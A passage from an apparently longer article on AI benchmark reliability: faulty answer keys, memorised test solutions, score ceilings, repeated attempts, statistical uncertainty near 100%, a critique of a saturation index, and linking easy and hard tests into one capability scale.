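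That auditor was itself a model, Claude Opus 5.5. On 94 of the questions that every model had missed, at least eight models gave the same answer, and on 45 of these the auditor independently chose that answer too. This could mean that the answer key was wrong, or that the models had all learned the same misconception. The researchers released the flagged questions so that clinicians could decide which.

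GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, shows how hard that decision can be. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the top three models scored between 94.7% and 95.5% in September 2026, so the leader missed about nine questions. The company has stopped running the test on new models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched 19,164 questions from many benchmarks for signs of a wrong answer key, and six of the questions it flagged came from GPQA Diamond. On these, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models converged on one answer that the key counts as wrong.

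A wrong answer key would produce this, but so would a convincing wrong option, and GPQA's wrong options were written to look plausible to people outside the field. The study treated the keys as correct because non-experts couldn't reliably check them, so it didn't determine which explanation applies. Six doubtful questions could account for most of the top-scoring model's remaining errors or for none of them.

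### What makes a sound question hard

Some questions are hard because few people have written down the answer. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in a hummingbird. A model can't work out the number by reasoning if it hasn't learned the relevant anatomy.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs independent tests of AI models, replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond. This refined version, from the exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68% overall, scoring 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge. GPT-6 Astra also scored 78% on reasoning, but 50% on knowledge. The models took the test without tools, so they might score higher with a search engine, although the original questions were meant to resist a simple search.

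Long chains of reasoning are hard because one bad step can spoil the result, as the previous section described. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 sound or repaired physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. In several cases the model did most of the work correctly and then failed at the end. One problem asked for the sum of three numbers. The model correctly found the numbers to be 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it reported the sum of their reciprocals instead.

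In another case, the model judged that a system was superconducting but overlooked a limit, explicitly allowed in the question, in which electrons can't move between sites. In a third problem, about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points, although this needs an extra assumption when fragments land at different times. Better checking might have prevented these failures, none of which came from ignorance of obscure physics. Remaining errors of this kind may therefore shrink faster than those that depend on rare facts.

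A benchmark's designers can also make it hard by keeping only the questions that current models fail. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper that describes HLE, reports more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which went to human reviewers, who approved the final 2,500. One contributor wrote in *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day) that several models would often fail a question but at least one would get it right, which disqualified it.

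The first scores on HLE were therefore very low, with 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. The paper acknowledges that this was partly by design. The designers had removed questions that the models answered correctly, so the scores are little evidence of how far the models were from expert knowledge in general. The scores were above zero because models answer inconsistently, and some later got questions right that they had failed during selection.

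Artificial Analysis similarly revised CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, by removing the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it can also solve the 30 that were removed, it would score 84% on the full set. Removing easy questions leaves more room for scores to rise, but it moves a model back down the S-curve even though the model hasn't changed.

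Selecting for failure has a worse side effect of concentrating faulty questions. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and current models can solve 80% of the sound ones. A filter that keeps only the questions models fail will keep 190 of the 950 sound questions and, assuming no model happens to match a wrong key, all 50 faulty ones. This raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%. If the models could solve 95% of the sound questions, about half of the questions kept would be faulty. Designers who use this method therefore need more careful reviewers as models improve.

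### Faulty questions and faulty tests

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults. In the mathematics problems it examined, some answer keys treated a yearly percentage loss as the same amount lost each year, which gives the wrong value from the second year on. Other problems were unclear about timing or units.

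HLE is the best-known difficult benchmark with many faults. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and a group of experts to check the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) gives the number of questions as 321 and adds that the literature supported about half of the answers, while about 20% depended on interpretation.

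FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail. The review process probably let more errors through. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. Scale AI later did its own check and found an error rate of 18%. The gap between 18% and 29% depends partly on how errors are counted. On a health-focused subset, counting expert disagreement differently raises its rate from 18% to 25%.

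In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the necessary knowledge. The 73% that were revised or left uncertain were not necessarily all wrong. The researchers were conservative about accepting questions, and more than half of the 19 kinds of defect in their classification concern the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect the score.

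Their tests of eight models give a rough estimate of how many questions have faults that do matter. Scores rose by 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose statement or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, the faulty ones made up roughly a quarter of the set, which is close to the estimates for chemistry and biology.

Easy benchmarks have faults too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one of several models had missed. They removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and corrected the answer to another. One faulty question described ten cattle stalls and later referred to "the twenty stalls". The average model's errors fell from 10.1 to 5.2,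 so about half of its apparent mistakes were due to faults in the benchmark.

The same method gave a very different result on high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Only two of 270 were bad, including one that asked about a curve but omitted its equations. After cleaning, the average number of errors fell only from 20.5 to 19.5, so nearly all the mistakes were real. The last few percent on an old benchmark therefore may not be noise. On the cleaned reading questions, Vendrow and colleagues found that several models, when asked which of two events came later, chose the earlier one more than 85% of the time.

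Programming benchmarks replace the answer key with tests that run the model's code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests, which the project's programmers wrote to check their own fix. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

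In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single missing solution to an equation, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three problems.

OpenAI then recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. Some of the benchmark's faults raise scores instead of lowering them, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass.

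| Benchmark | Size of set or sample | Closely examined | Faulty | Faulty share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | questions that any model missed | 27 | 9% |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 270 | questions that any model missed | 2 | 0.7% |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | 321 | 321 | about 93 | 29% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 43% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | 16% |
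| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 286 | 200 to 249 | 27% to 34% |

Where auditors examined only the questions that models failed, the figure in the last column is a minimum, since auditors can miss a faulty question when the models give the answer in the key. The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, is bound to be higher than the rate for the whole benchmark, because it applies to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faults are more common.

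### A hidden ceiling of 95%

Faulty questions also make steady progress look slower. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys and that no model ever matches one. A perfect solver would then score 95%, and every other model would score 95% of what it would with correct keys. If the true scores of three successive models rose in equal steps of log-odds, as in the previous section's table, both steps would be smaller in their measured scores, and the second would be smaller than the first.

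| True score | True gain in log-odds | Observed score | Apparent gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.0% | – | 85.5% | – |
| 96.4% | 1.1 | 91.6% | 0.62 |
| 98.8% | 1.1 | 93.9% | 0.33 |

Someone who didn't know about the faulty questions would conclude that progress had nearly halved between the two steps, when it hadn't changed. Switching from percentages to log-odds doesn't fix this, because log-odds remove the effect of a ceiling only if the ceiling is at 100%.

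Observed errors fall by a little more than half, from 14.5% to 6.1% of the questions, while real mistakes fall from 9.5% to about 1.1%. Faulty questions cause about a third of the errors in the first model's published score, but more than four out of five in the third model's. A fault rate that hardly matters in the middle of the curve can therefore account for most of the errors near the top.

If the ceiling is known, scores can be corrected by dividing them by it, as Epoch AI does before fitting its curves. But the result is sensitive to the estimate of the ceiling. If an auditor missed some of the faulty questions and put the ceiling at 97%, the corrected steps would be 0.83 and 0.56, and progress would still appear to slow. Akhtar and colleagues avoid an audit by using the highest score any model has achieved in place of the ceiling. That works for spotting benchmarks whose scores have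 bunched together, but it can't show whether the benchmark or the best model's own limits kept it from scoring higher.

### Scores above the fair ceiling

A model that reasons correctly should be marked wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong. If a model's score is higher than the percentage of sound questions, it must be getting credit for some answers it couldn't have worked out, and memorisation is an obvious explanation. The answers to many benchmarks are on the public internet and can end up in training data.

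On SWE-bench Verified, the 82 faulty tasks imply a ceiling of about 84% if their tests reject every reasonable solution and the other tasks are sound. The best published score at the time of the audit was below that, at 80.9%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, so even a score below the ceiling can include points that an honest solver would have had little chance of earning.

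In one of these tasks, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't requested in the bug report. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced specific details of some official fixes, and Gemini did so from a task's ID alone.

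This is strong evidence that some of the solutions were in the models' training data. The number of points this exposure added is less clear, since a model may have memorized a fix it could have written anyway.

Models can also exceed a ceiling without cheating. Frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months, although about 30% of the tasks are broken. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks have weak tests that accept bad solutions. The human reviewers gave this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves about 25% of tasks with faults that could block a good solution, so the ceiling is about 75%, or about 77% using the agents' figures. A score of 80.3% exceeds both ceilings, so models must have passed some tasks that the reviewers thought unfair.

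The models might have remembered the solutions or guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code. OpenAI's earlier check for memorised solutions had found far fewer signs of them on this benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete official fix. On exams with written answers, a model can similarly match a wrong answer key by making the same common mistake as the person who wrote it. A score above the ceiling is a reason to look for memorised answers, but it may have another cause.

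### Answers that change between attempts

Two models can both score 90% for different reasons. One might always solve the same 90% of the questions and never solve the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of solving each question. After four attempts at each question, the first model has solved the same 90%. The second has solved nearly all of them at least once, but only about 66% on all four attempts. Someone who needs one good answer and can recognise it would prefer the second model, while someone who has to rely on each answer would prefer the first, at least for the questions it can solve.

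On the 116 HLE-Physics questions that remained after the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7% over four attempts (mean@4) and solved 91.4% of the questions at least once (pass@4). If every question had been equally hard for the model and the attempts independent, it would have solved 99.8% at least once. So it consistently failed some questions and solved others only some of the time.

These two numbers also limit how many questions the model could have solved on all four attempts. It gave 365 correct answers in 464 attempts and solved 106 questions at least once. At the low end, it solved 47 questions (41%) on all four attempts and the other 59 exactly three times. At the high end, it solved 74% on all four attempts and nearly all the other questions it solved only once. The share of questions someone could rely on it to solve is therefore between 41% and 74%, which is below the headline score.

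On the repaired CMT-Benchmark, most of the remaining errors come from inconsistency. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.2%, but it failed only one of the 49 questions on all four attempts. The gap between a model's average score and the share of questions it solves at least once can be even wider for weaker models. GLM-5.3-Flash, a fast open model, averaged 51.1% on HLE-Physics but solved 78.4% of the questions at least once.

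A high pass@4 is useful only if someone can tell which attempt was right. Programmers can often run a test, and a mathematician can use a proof checker, but a patient given four different diagnoses is not much better off than a patient given one. Guessing also inflates pass@4. On a four-option test, blind guesses would be right at least once in four attempts on 68% of the questions.

Published scores often lack the data to show whether a model can't answer a question or just answers it inconsistently. Artificial Analysis runs each question in the hard version of CritPt five times but each HLE-Diamond question only once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. One attempt per question is enough to estimate an average over 1,000 questions, but it can't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 would miss the same 32% of questions next time.

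### What a late gain is worth

A rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures. For a system that handles 1,000 requests a day, that means 10 failures instead of 20. How much this matters depends mainly on how harmful a failure is and whether anyone would catch it.

Suppose a person can check an answer for $1 and always spots a mistake. If an undetected mistake costs $75, the expected loss without checking is $1.50 per answer at 98% accuracy and $0.75 at 99%. The extra point of accuracy therefore makes it sensible to stop checking, which could change how a whole office works. If a mistake costs $10, checking isn't worthwhile even at 98%, and the improvement saves ten cents per answer. If a mistake costs $10,000, someone should check every answer at either accuracy, and the improvement only means one fewer correction per hundred answers.

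Late gains matter more when a task has many steps that nobody checks. In the previous section's 50-step example, raising the accuracy per step from 98% to 99% lifts the completion rate from 36% to 61%. A model that corrects its own mistakes benefits less from the extra percentage point, because it would have recovered from some of the failures anyway.

This is one reason people disagree about the simple mistakes that strong models still make. Vendrow and colleagues worry about them because people use models in fields like medicine and finance, where a basic error can do serious harm. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong. It treats this as a trick question that people also get wrong, and suggests that such slips may have little practical importance because models would tend to catch them during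 a longer task. That is plausible for a programming agent that can run its code and see it fail, but less convincing when someone acts immediately on a single answer.

How useful a gain is also depends on its source. If a model climbs from 98% to 99% by answering more consistently, users will probably notice the benefit on many kinds of task. If it has learned a few more facts about hummingbirds, the gain is real but matters to few people. If it has memorised the expected answers to faulty questions, the gain has no use outside the benchmark.

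Even a real gain in a benchmark score may reflect little improvement at the work people want done. GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected scores were close to 90% on five of the six physics benchmarks, which all consist of problems with a definite answer. Ansari and colleagues also tested AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of this kind had succeeded on open problems in mathematics, but they made much less progress in physics and did not fully solve any of the problems.

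## Why scores near the ceiling stop separating models

Even when every question on a benchmark is sound, a model that scores 99% may be no better than one that scores 98%. On a 200-question test, the first model made two mistakes and the second made four, so a couple of lucky answers could account for the difference. A large difference in ability can also change the score too little for anyone to notice.

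### The standard error of a score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of the ones its designers could have asked, and a model's answers can change between attempts. With other questions, or on another run, the same model would get a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For n independent questions that are marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

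standard error of the score = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If researchers kept drawing new sets of questions and calculating new intervals, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

The standard error shrinks near the top because p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at a score of 50% to 0.0099 at 99%. But the score also responds less to capability there, rising by only a · p · (1 − p) per unit on a logistic curve. Dividing the standard error by this rate gives the uncertainty in units of capability, 1 / (a√(np(1 − p))). When a is 1, this is the standard error of the log-odds:

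standard error of the log-odds = 1 / √(np(1 − p))

Now p(1 − p) is in the denominator, so the error grows as the score approaches 100%. The table shows both errors for a test of 500 questions.

| Score | Expected mistakes | Standard error of the score | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 2.2 points | 0.09 |
| 90% | 50 | 1.3 points | 0.15 |
| 98% | 10 | 0.6 points | 0.32 |
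| 99% | 5 | 0.4 points | 0.45 |

A score of 99% is therefore about five times as precise as a score of 50% when measured in points, but only about a fifth as precise when measured in log-odds. The log-odds are less precise because they depend on only five mistakes, and the model could easily have made three or seven by chance. Its score would then have been 99.4% or 98.6%, which are almost the same, but its log-odds would have been 5.1 or 4.3.

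*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard result from item response theory. The information that one question provides about a model's capability is a²p(1 − p), where a is how sharply the question discriminates between stronger and weaker models and p is the model's chance of answering it correctly. For a given a, the information is greatest when p is one half. A question that a model gets right 99% of the time provides about 1/25 as much information as an equally discriminating question that it gets right half the time.

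### Two equal steps in capability

The steps from 50% to 67% and from 98% to 99% are both worth about 0.70 in log-odds. If the benchmark follows the logistic formula, they require the same gain in capability, but they are not equally easy to detect. Suppose the two models answer separate samples of n questions each. The gap between their scores equals 1.96 standard errors of the difference when

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

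Separating models that score 50% and 67% takes 3.84 × 0.471 / 0.0289, or about 63 questions per model. For 98% and 99%, it takes 3.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 1,130. The sum of the p(1 − p) terms is 16 times smaller for the higher pair, which reduces the number of questions needed, but the squared gap is 289 times smaller, so the higher pair still needs 18 times as many questions.

These numbers are still low. Chance makes the observed gap smaller than the true gap about as often as larger, so a test of this size would detect the difference only about half the time. Miller's method for planning a test adds 0.84 to the 1.96 to raise the chance of detection to 80%. The test then needs about 130 questions per model for the step from 50% to 67%, and about 2,300 for the step from 98% to 99%.

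Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example where researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap. Many well-known benchmarks are much smaller. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The top three models on Vals AI's leaderboard were only 0.8 points apart, a difference of one or two questions. That is very weak evidence about which model is best at science.

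### Perfect scores and short tests

The formula for the standard error breaks down when a model makes few or no mistakes. A perfect score gives a standard error of zero, even though the model might have missed another question. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual confidence interval for large samples, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of the usual intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

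Bowyer and his co-authors also simulated tests for models whose true accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Two better methods are the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero width when a model gets every question right or wrong, and a Bayesian interval based on the starting assumption that every accuracy is equally likely.

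For a model with 98 correct answers out of 100, the usual interval is 95.3% to 100.7%, while Wilson's is 93.0% to 99.4%. If the model gets all 100 right, Wilson's interval is 96.3% to 100%. This interval is narrow in percentage points, but in log-odds it starts at 3.3 and has no upper limit. A perfect score therefore gives a minimum for the model's capability but almost no information about how far above that minimum it is.

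### Comparing answers to the same questions

Models usually answer the same questions, which makes them easier to compare. The difference between two models' scores depends only on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The rest cancel out, including faulty questions that neither model gets credit for. The sign test calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if each question on which the models differ were equally likely to favour either model.

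Suppose model A misses 20 of 1,000 questions and model B misses 10. The strength of the evidence that B is better depends on how many questions both models miss.

| Missed by both | Missed only by A | Missed only by B | Chance of so uneven a split between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10% |

The scores are 98% and 99% in every row, but only the upper two rows meet the usual 5% standard. Someone who sees only a leaderboard can't tell which row applies. Benchmark organisers could solve this by publishing each model's result on every question.

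Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much results overlap between models in more than 100,000 pairs. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two similar models was close to p(1 − p), about half of what it would be for independent samples. At that variance, separating 98% from 99% would take about 570 questions instead of about 1,130. Among the exceptions, models that score near the guessing level on multiple-choice tests have results that behave more like independent samples.

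Asking each question several times also helps, because it averages out the variation in a model's answers. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points to be told apart if researchers treat their results as independent. Comparing answers problem by problem reduces the required difference to about 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

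Rerunning a test can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. If one model always solves the same 50 questions out of 100 and another always solves the same 52, a rerun will give the same result, but a new set of 100 could easily reverse the order. This uncertainty matters only when the score is used to measure a wider skill. If the benchmark is a list of important open problems, solving two more of them is an achievement in itself.

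When a test's questions are related, the simple formula for standard error can understate the uncertainty in a score. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP for Anthropic's models was about three times what the formula gives, which made the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

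Comparing many models also increases the chance of a false alarm. Five models make ten pairs. If the models were all equal and the ten comparisons independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one pair would seem to differ at the 5% level. Real comparisons overlap because each model appears in four pairs, so the figure is only a guide. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for these calculations whose corrections cover every pair, so researchers can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

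### Getting more from the questions

Since easy questions reveal little about strong models, Hofmann and colleagues choose questions to suit each model. Their method estimates the model's capability, gives it the question that should be most informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. They tested this on six open models at successive stages of training. A useful measure should generally rise as training continues, so they checked how closely the order of the scores matched the order of the stages, with 1 meaning a perfect match. With ten questions per benchmark, the match was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method of choosing questions.

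This delays saturation, but it stops helping once a model solves all of the benchmark's hardest questions. The method also needs earlier results from many models to estimate each question's difficulty, and those results may poorly predict which questions will be hard for a new kind of model.

Another approach is to compare how models reach their correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared pairs of transcripts from questions that strong models had already solved. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, these comparisons predicted capability better than a baseline did. The advantage shrank when the study kept only questions that more of the strongest models could solve, but the results still suggest that transcripts can reveal differences in capability that scores no longer show.

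### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

To measure how common saturation is, Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept benchmarks that were text-only, had clear scoring rules and recent results, and had appeared in at least five reports, then added others to cover gaps such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of the final 60, such as age, size and answer format.

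The study compares the highest score on each benchmark, s₁, with the fifth-highest, s₅. It divides the gap by an estimate of the noise to get R, then converts R to an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index falls from near 1 to near 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

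On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. This one-point gap is smaller than the estimated noise of 3.4 points for a test of that size. It gives an R of 0.30 and a saturation index of 0.92, which indicates very high saturation.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. In a regression that included many benchmark properties, older age and fewer questions were the two most consistently associated with higher saturation.

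Several popular precautions seemed to make no difference. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, and tests that required written answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average compared with 49.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This may be because experts write harder or more varied questions, but the groups still differed in age and probably in other ways. The study lists ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that resist saturation, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, so expert writing may only delay saturation.

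### How far the index can be trusted

The most questionable part of the index is the √n inside the noise estimate, where the ordinary formula has n. The index therefore treats a 500-question test as if it had 22 questions, and a 10,000-question test as if it had 100. Akhtar and colleagues did this because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with n, size would dominate the result. Related questions are another reason to use a number below n, but the square root is much too small. The index counts DROP's 9,622 questions as 98, while Miller's results suggest about 1,000.

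Using the full n changes the level of at least four of the five benchmarks that the study presents as worked examples.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with the full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (borderline high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
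| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

LiveBench also drops a level, from very high to the lower edge of high. In the study's own check, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks stayed at the same level when it used the full n, but their order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated. The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on a choice of n that has no strong statistical justification.

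Using the full n would cause a different problem. Five equally good models will get different scores by chance, and the index compares the highest with the lowest. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed, the average gap between those two scores is about 1.64 standard errors of a difference. That gap gives an index of 0.07, or "low" saturation, even though the models are equally good. The square root partly offsets this by exaggerating the noise. A better index would use a realistic number of questions and account for comparing the best and worst of five models.

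The index can also be high when the models are far below the ceiling. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leading model always counts as having reached it. Five models that scored between 3% and 4% on a 500-question test would get an index of 0.97, higher than MATH-500's. LiveBench gets 0.99 with its leading models at about 79%, which the study describes as stagnation rather than completion of the task. Models may therefore still have plenty of room to improve on at least one of the 29 benchmarks.

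The link between test size and saturation is partly built into the index, because its formula includes the number of questions, n. Suppose the top and fifth scores are 92% and 89%. The index is 0.95 if the test has 100 questions and 0.59 if it has 10,000, even though the scores are the same. Larger tests do separate models better because their standard error is smaller, so the advice to write more questions is sound, but the regression isn't independent evidence for it.

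The finding on age is weaker than the rise from 42.9% to 54.5% suggests. The trend was not statistically significant on its own, and it comes from comparing different benchmarks at one time instead of following each benchmark as it ages. Age was a more consistent predictor in the regression. Models may catch up with old tests, or developers may tune models to them, but the study can't distinguish these causes.

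The conclusion about private test sets has even less support, because only four of the 60 benchmarks had one. If two of those four were saturated, a 95% Wilson interval for the share among all such benchmarks would run from 15% to 85%. Private questions could therefore reduce saturation substantially without this study detecting it. The result for answer format is better supported because it compares 28 multiple-choice or similar benchmarks with 31 that required open-ended answers, but the study could still miss a moderate difference between groups of this size.

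*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), by other researchers, extends the index to seven writing benchmarks. Writing has no answer key, so such tests usually depend on judges. Akhtar and colleagues caution that judges' scores need a different estimate of the noise.

The index also depends on leaderboards that may be out of date. The MATH-500 scores come from 2025 models such as o3 and Grok 4, and newer results may never appear. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MATH-500 or MMLU. They may have considered these tests too easy to be useful, or left them out to save money or to highlight other results. Indian models have their best scores on these two benchmarks, and readers have no current frontier results to compare them with.

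## Joining easy and hard tests into one capability scale

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually move to a harder one, and scores fall even though no model has become worse. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, so a chart that switched from one to the other in November 2026 would show the same model dropping about 25 points. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a longer record of AI progress requires joining several tests.

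### What a new version does to an index

Averaging many benchmarks doesn't avoid the problem, because the average changes whenever the set of benchmarks changes. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of results in office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists versions of the index from 1.0 in January 2024 to 5.0.1 in November 2026. The company added the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, in August 2025 and removed it the following January. It removed GPQA Diamond in September 2026.

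Artificial Analysis released version 5 on October 27, 2026. It added FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. It also revised or replaced three tests and dropped three others. New and revised tests now make up 65% of the weight.

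Some scores fell, but GPT-6 Astra's rose from 53 points in early September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the model's results, to 57 under version 5. Smaller revisions in September may account for part of the difference. The model was the same, so the extra four points don't mean it became more capable.

Changing the tests also changed how much a point is worth. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points more at its highest level of reasoning effort than at its lowest under version 4.3, and 20 points more under version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap grew from 20 points to 29. Because the first gap doubled and the second grew by less than half, no single scaling factor can convert differences between old scores into differences between new ones.

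This makes trends across versions hard to interpret. The best open-weights model (one that outsiders can download now or once its developer releases it) was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 and is 12 points behind under version 5. Someone who joined the two series would think that open models had suddenly fallen far behind. Readers can't tell from the two averages alone whether the new tests exposed a difference that the old ones hid or put more weight on skills in which the leaders happen to be strong.

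The website Globaia had used the index to chart the AI race since 2023. But Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models for version 5, so in November Globaia switched its chart to an index from Epoch AI.

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an estimate of general capability from item response theory. It is meant to stay consistent over time, so that the company can compare models released years apart. The company uses it to chart progress and track how the price of a given level of capability changes, and still uses the Intelligence Index to compare today's models.

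School examiners have long had to compare scores from tests with different questions. The blogger datamager notes that the SAT, an American university entrance exam, gets new questions every year, yet a score from 2015 is comparable with one from 2025. Datamager applied the same approach to AI models and found that the best available model's score had risen by nearly 1,900 points in three and a half years. That number means little by itself, because whoever builds such a scale chooses the size of a point.

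### How stitching works

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, call their method stitching. It starts from a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, filled in wherever a score is available. The method assumes that every score follows the logistic formula, in which the log-odds equal a(C − D). It then fits a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope a for each benchmark, to match all the available scores as closely as possible. Difficulty is inferred from the scores rather than rated by hand, so a benchmark comes out as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it.

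Suppose that three models have taken an easy test, a hard test or both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 88% | 3.5 |

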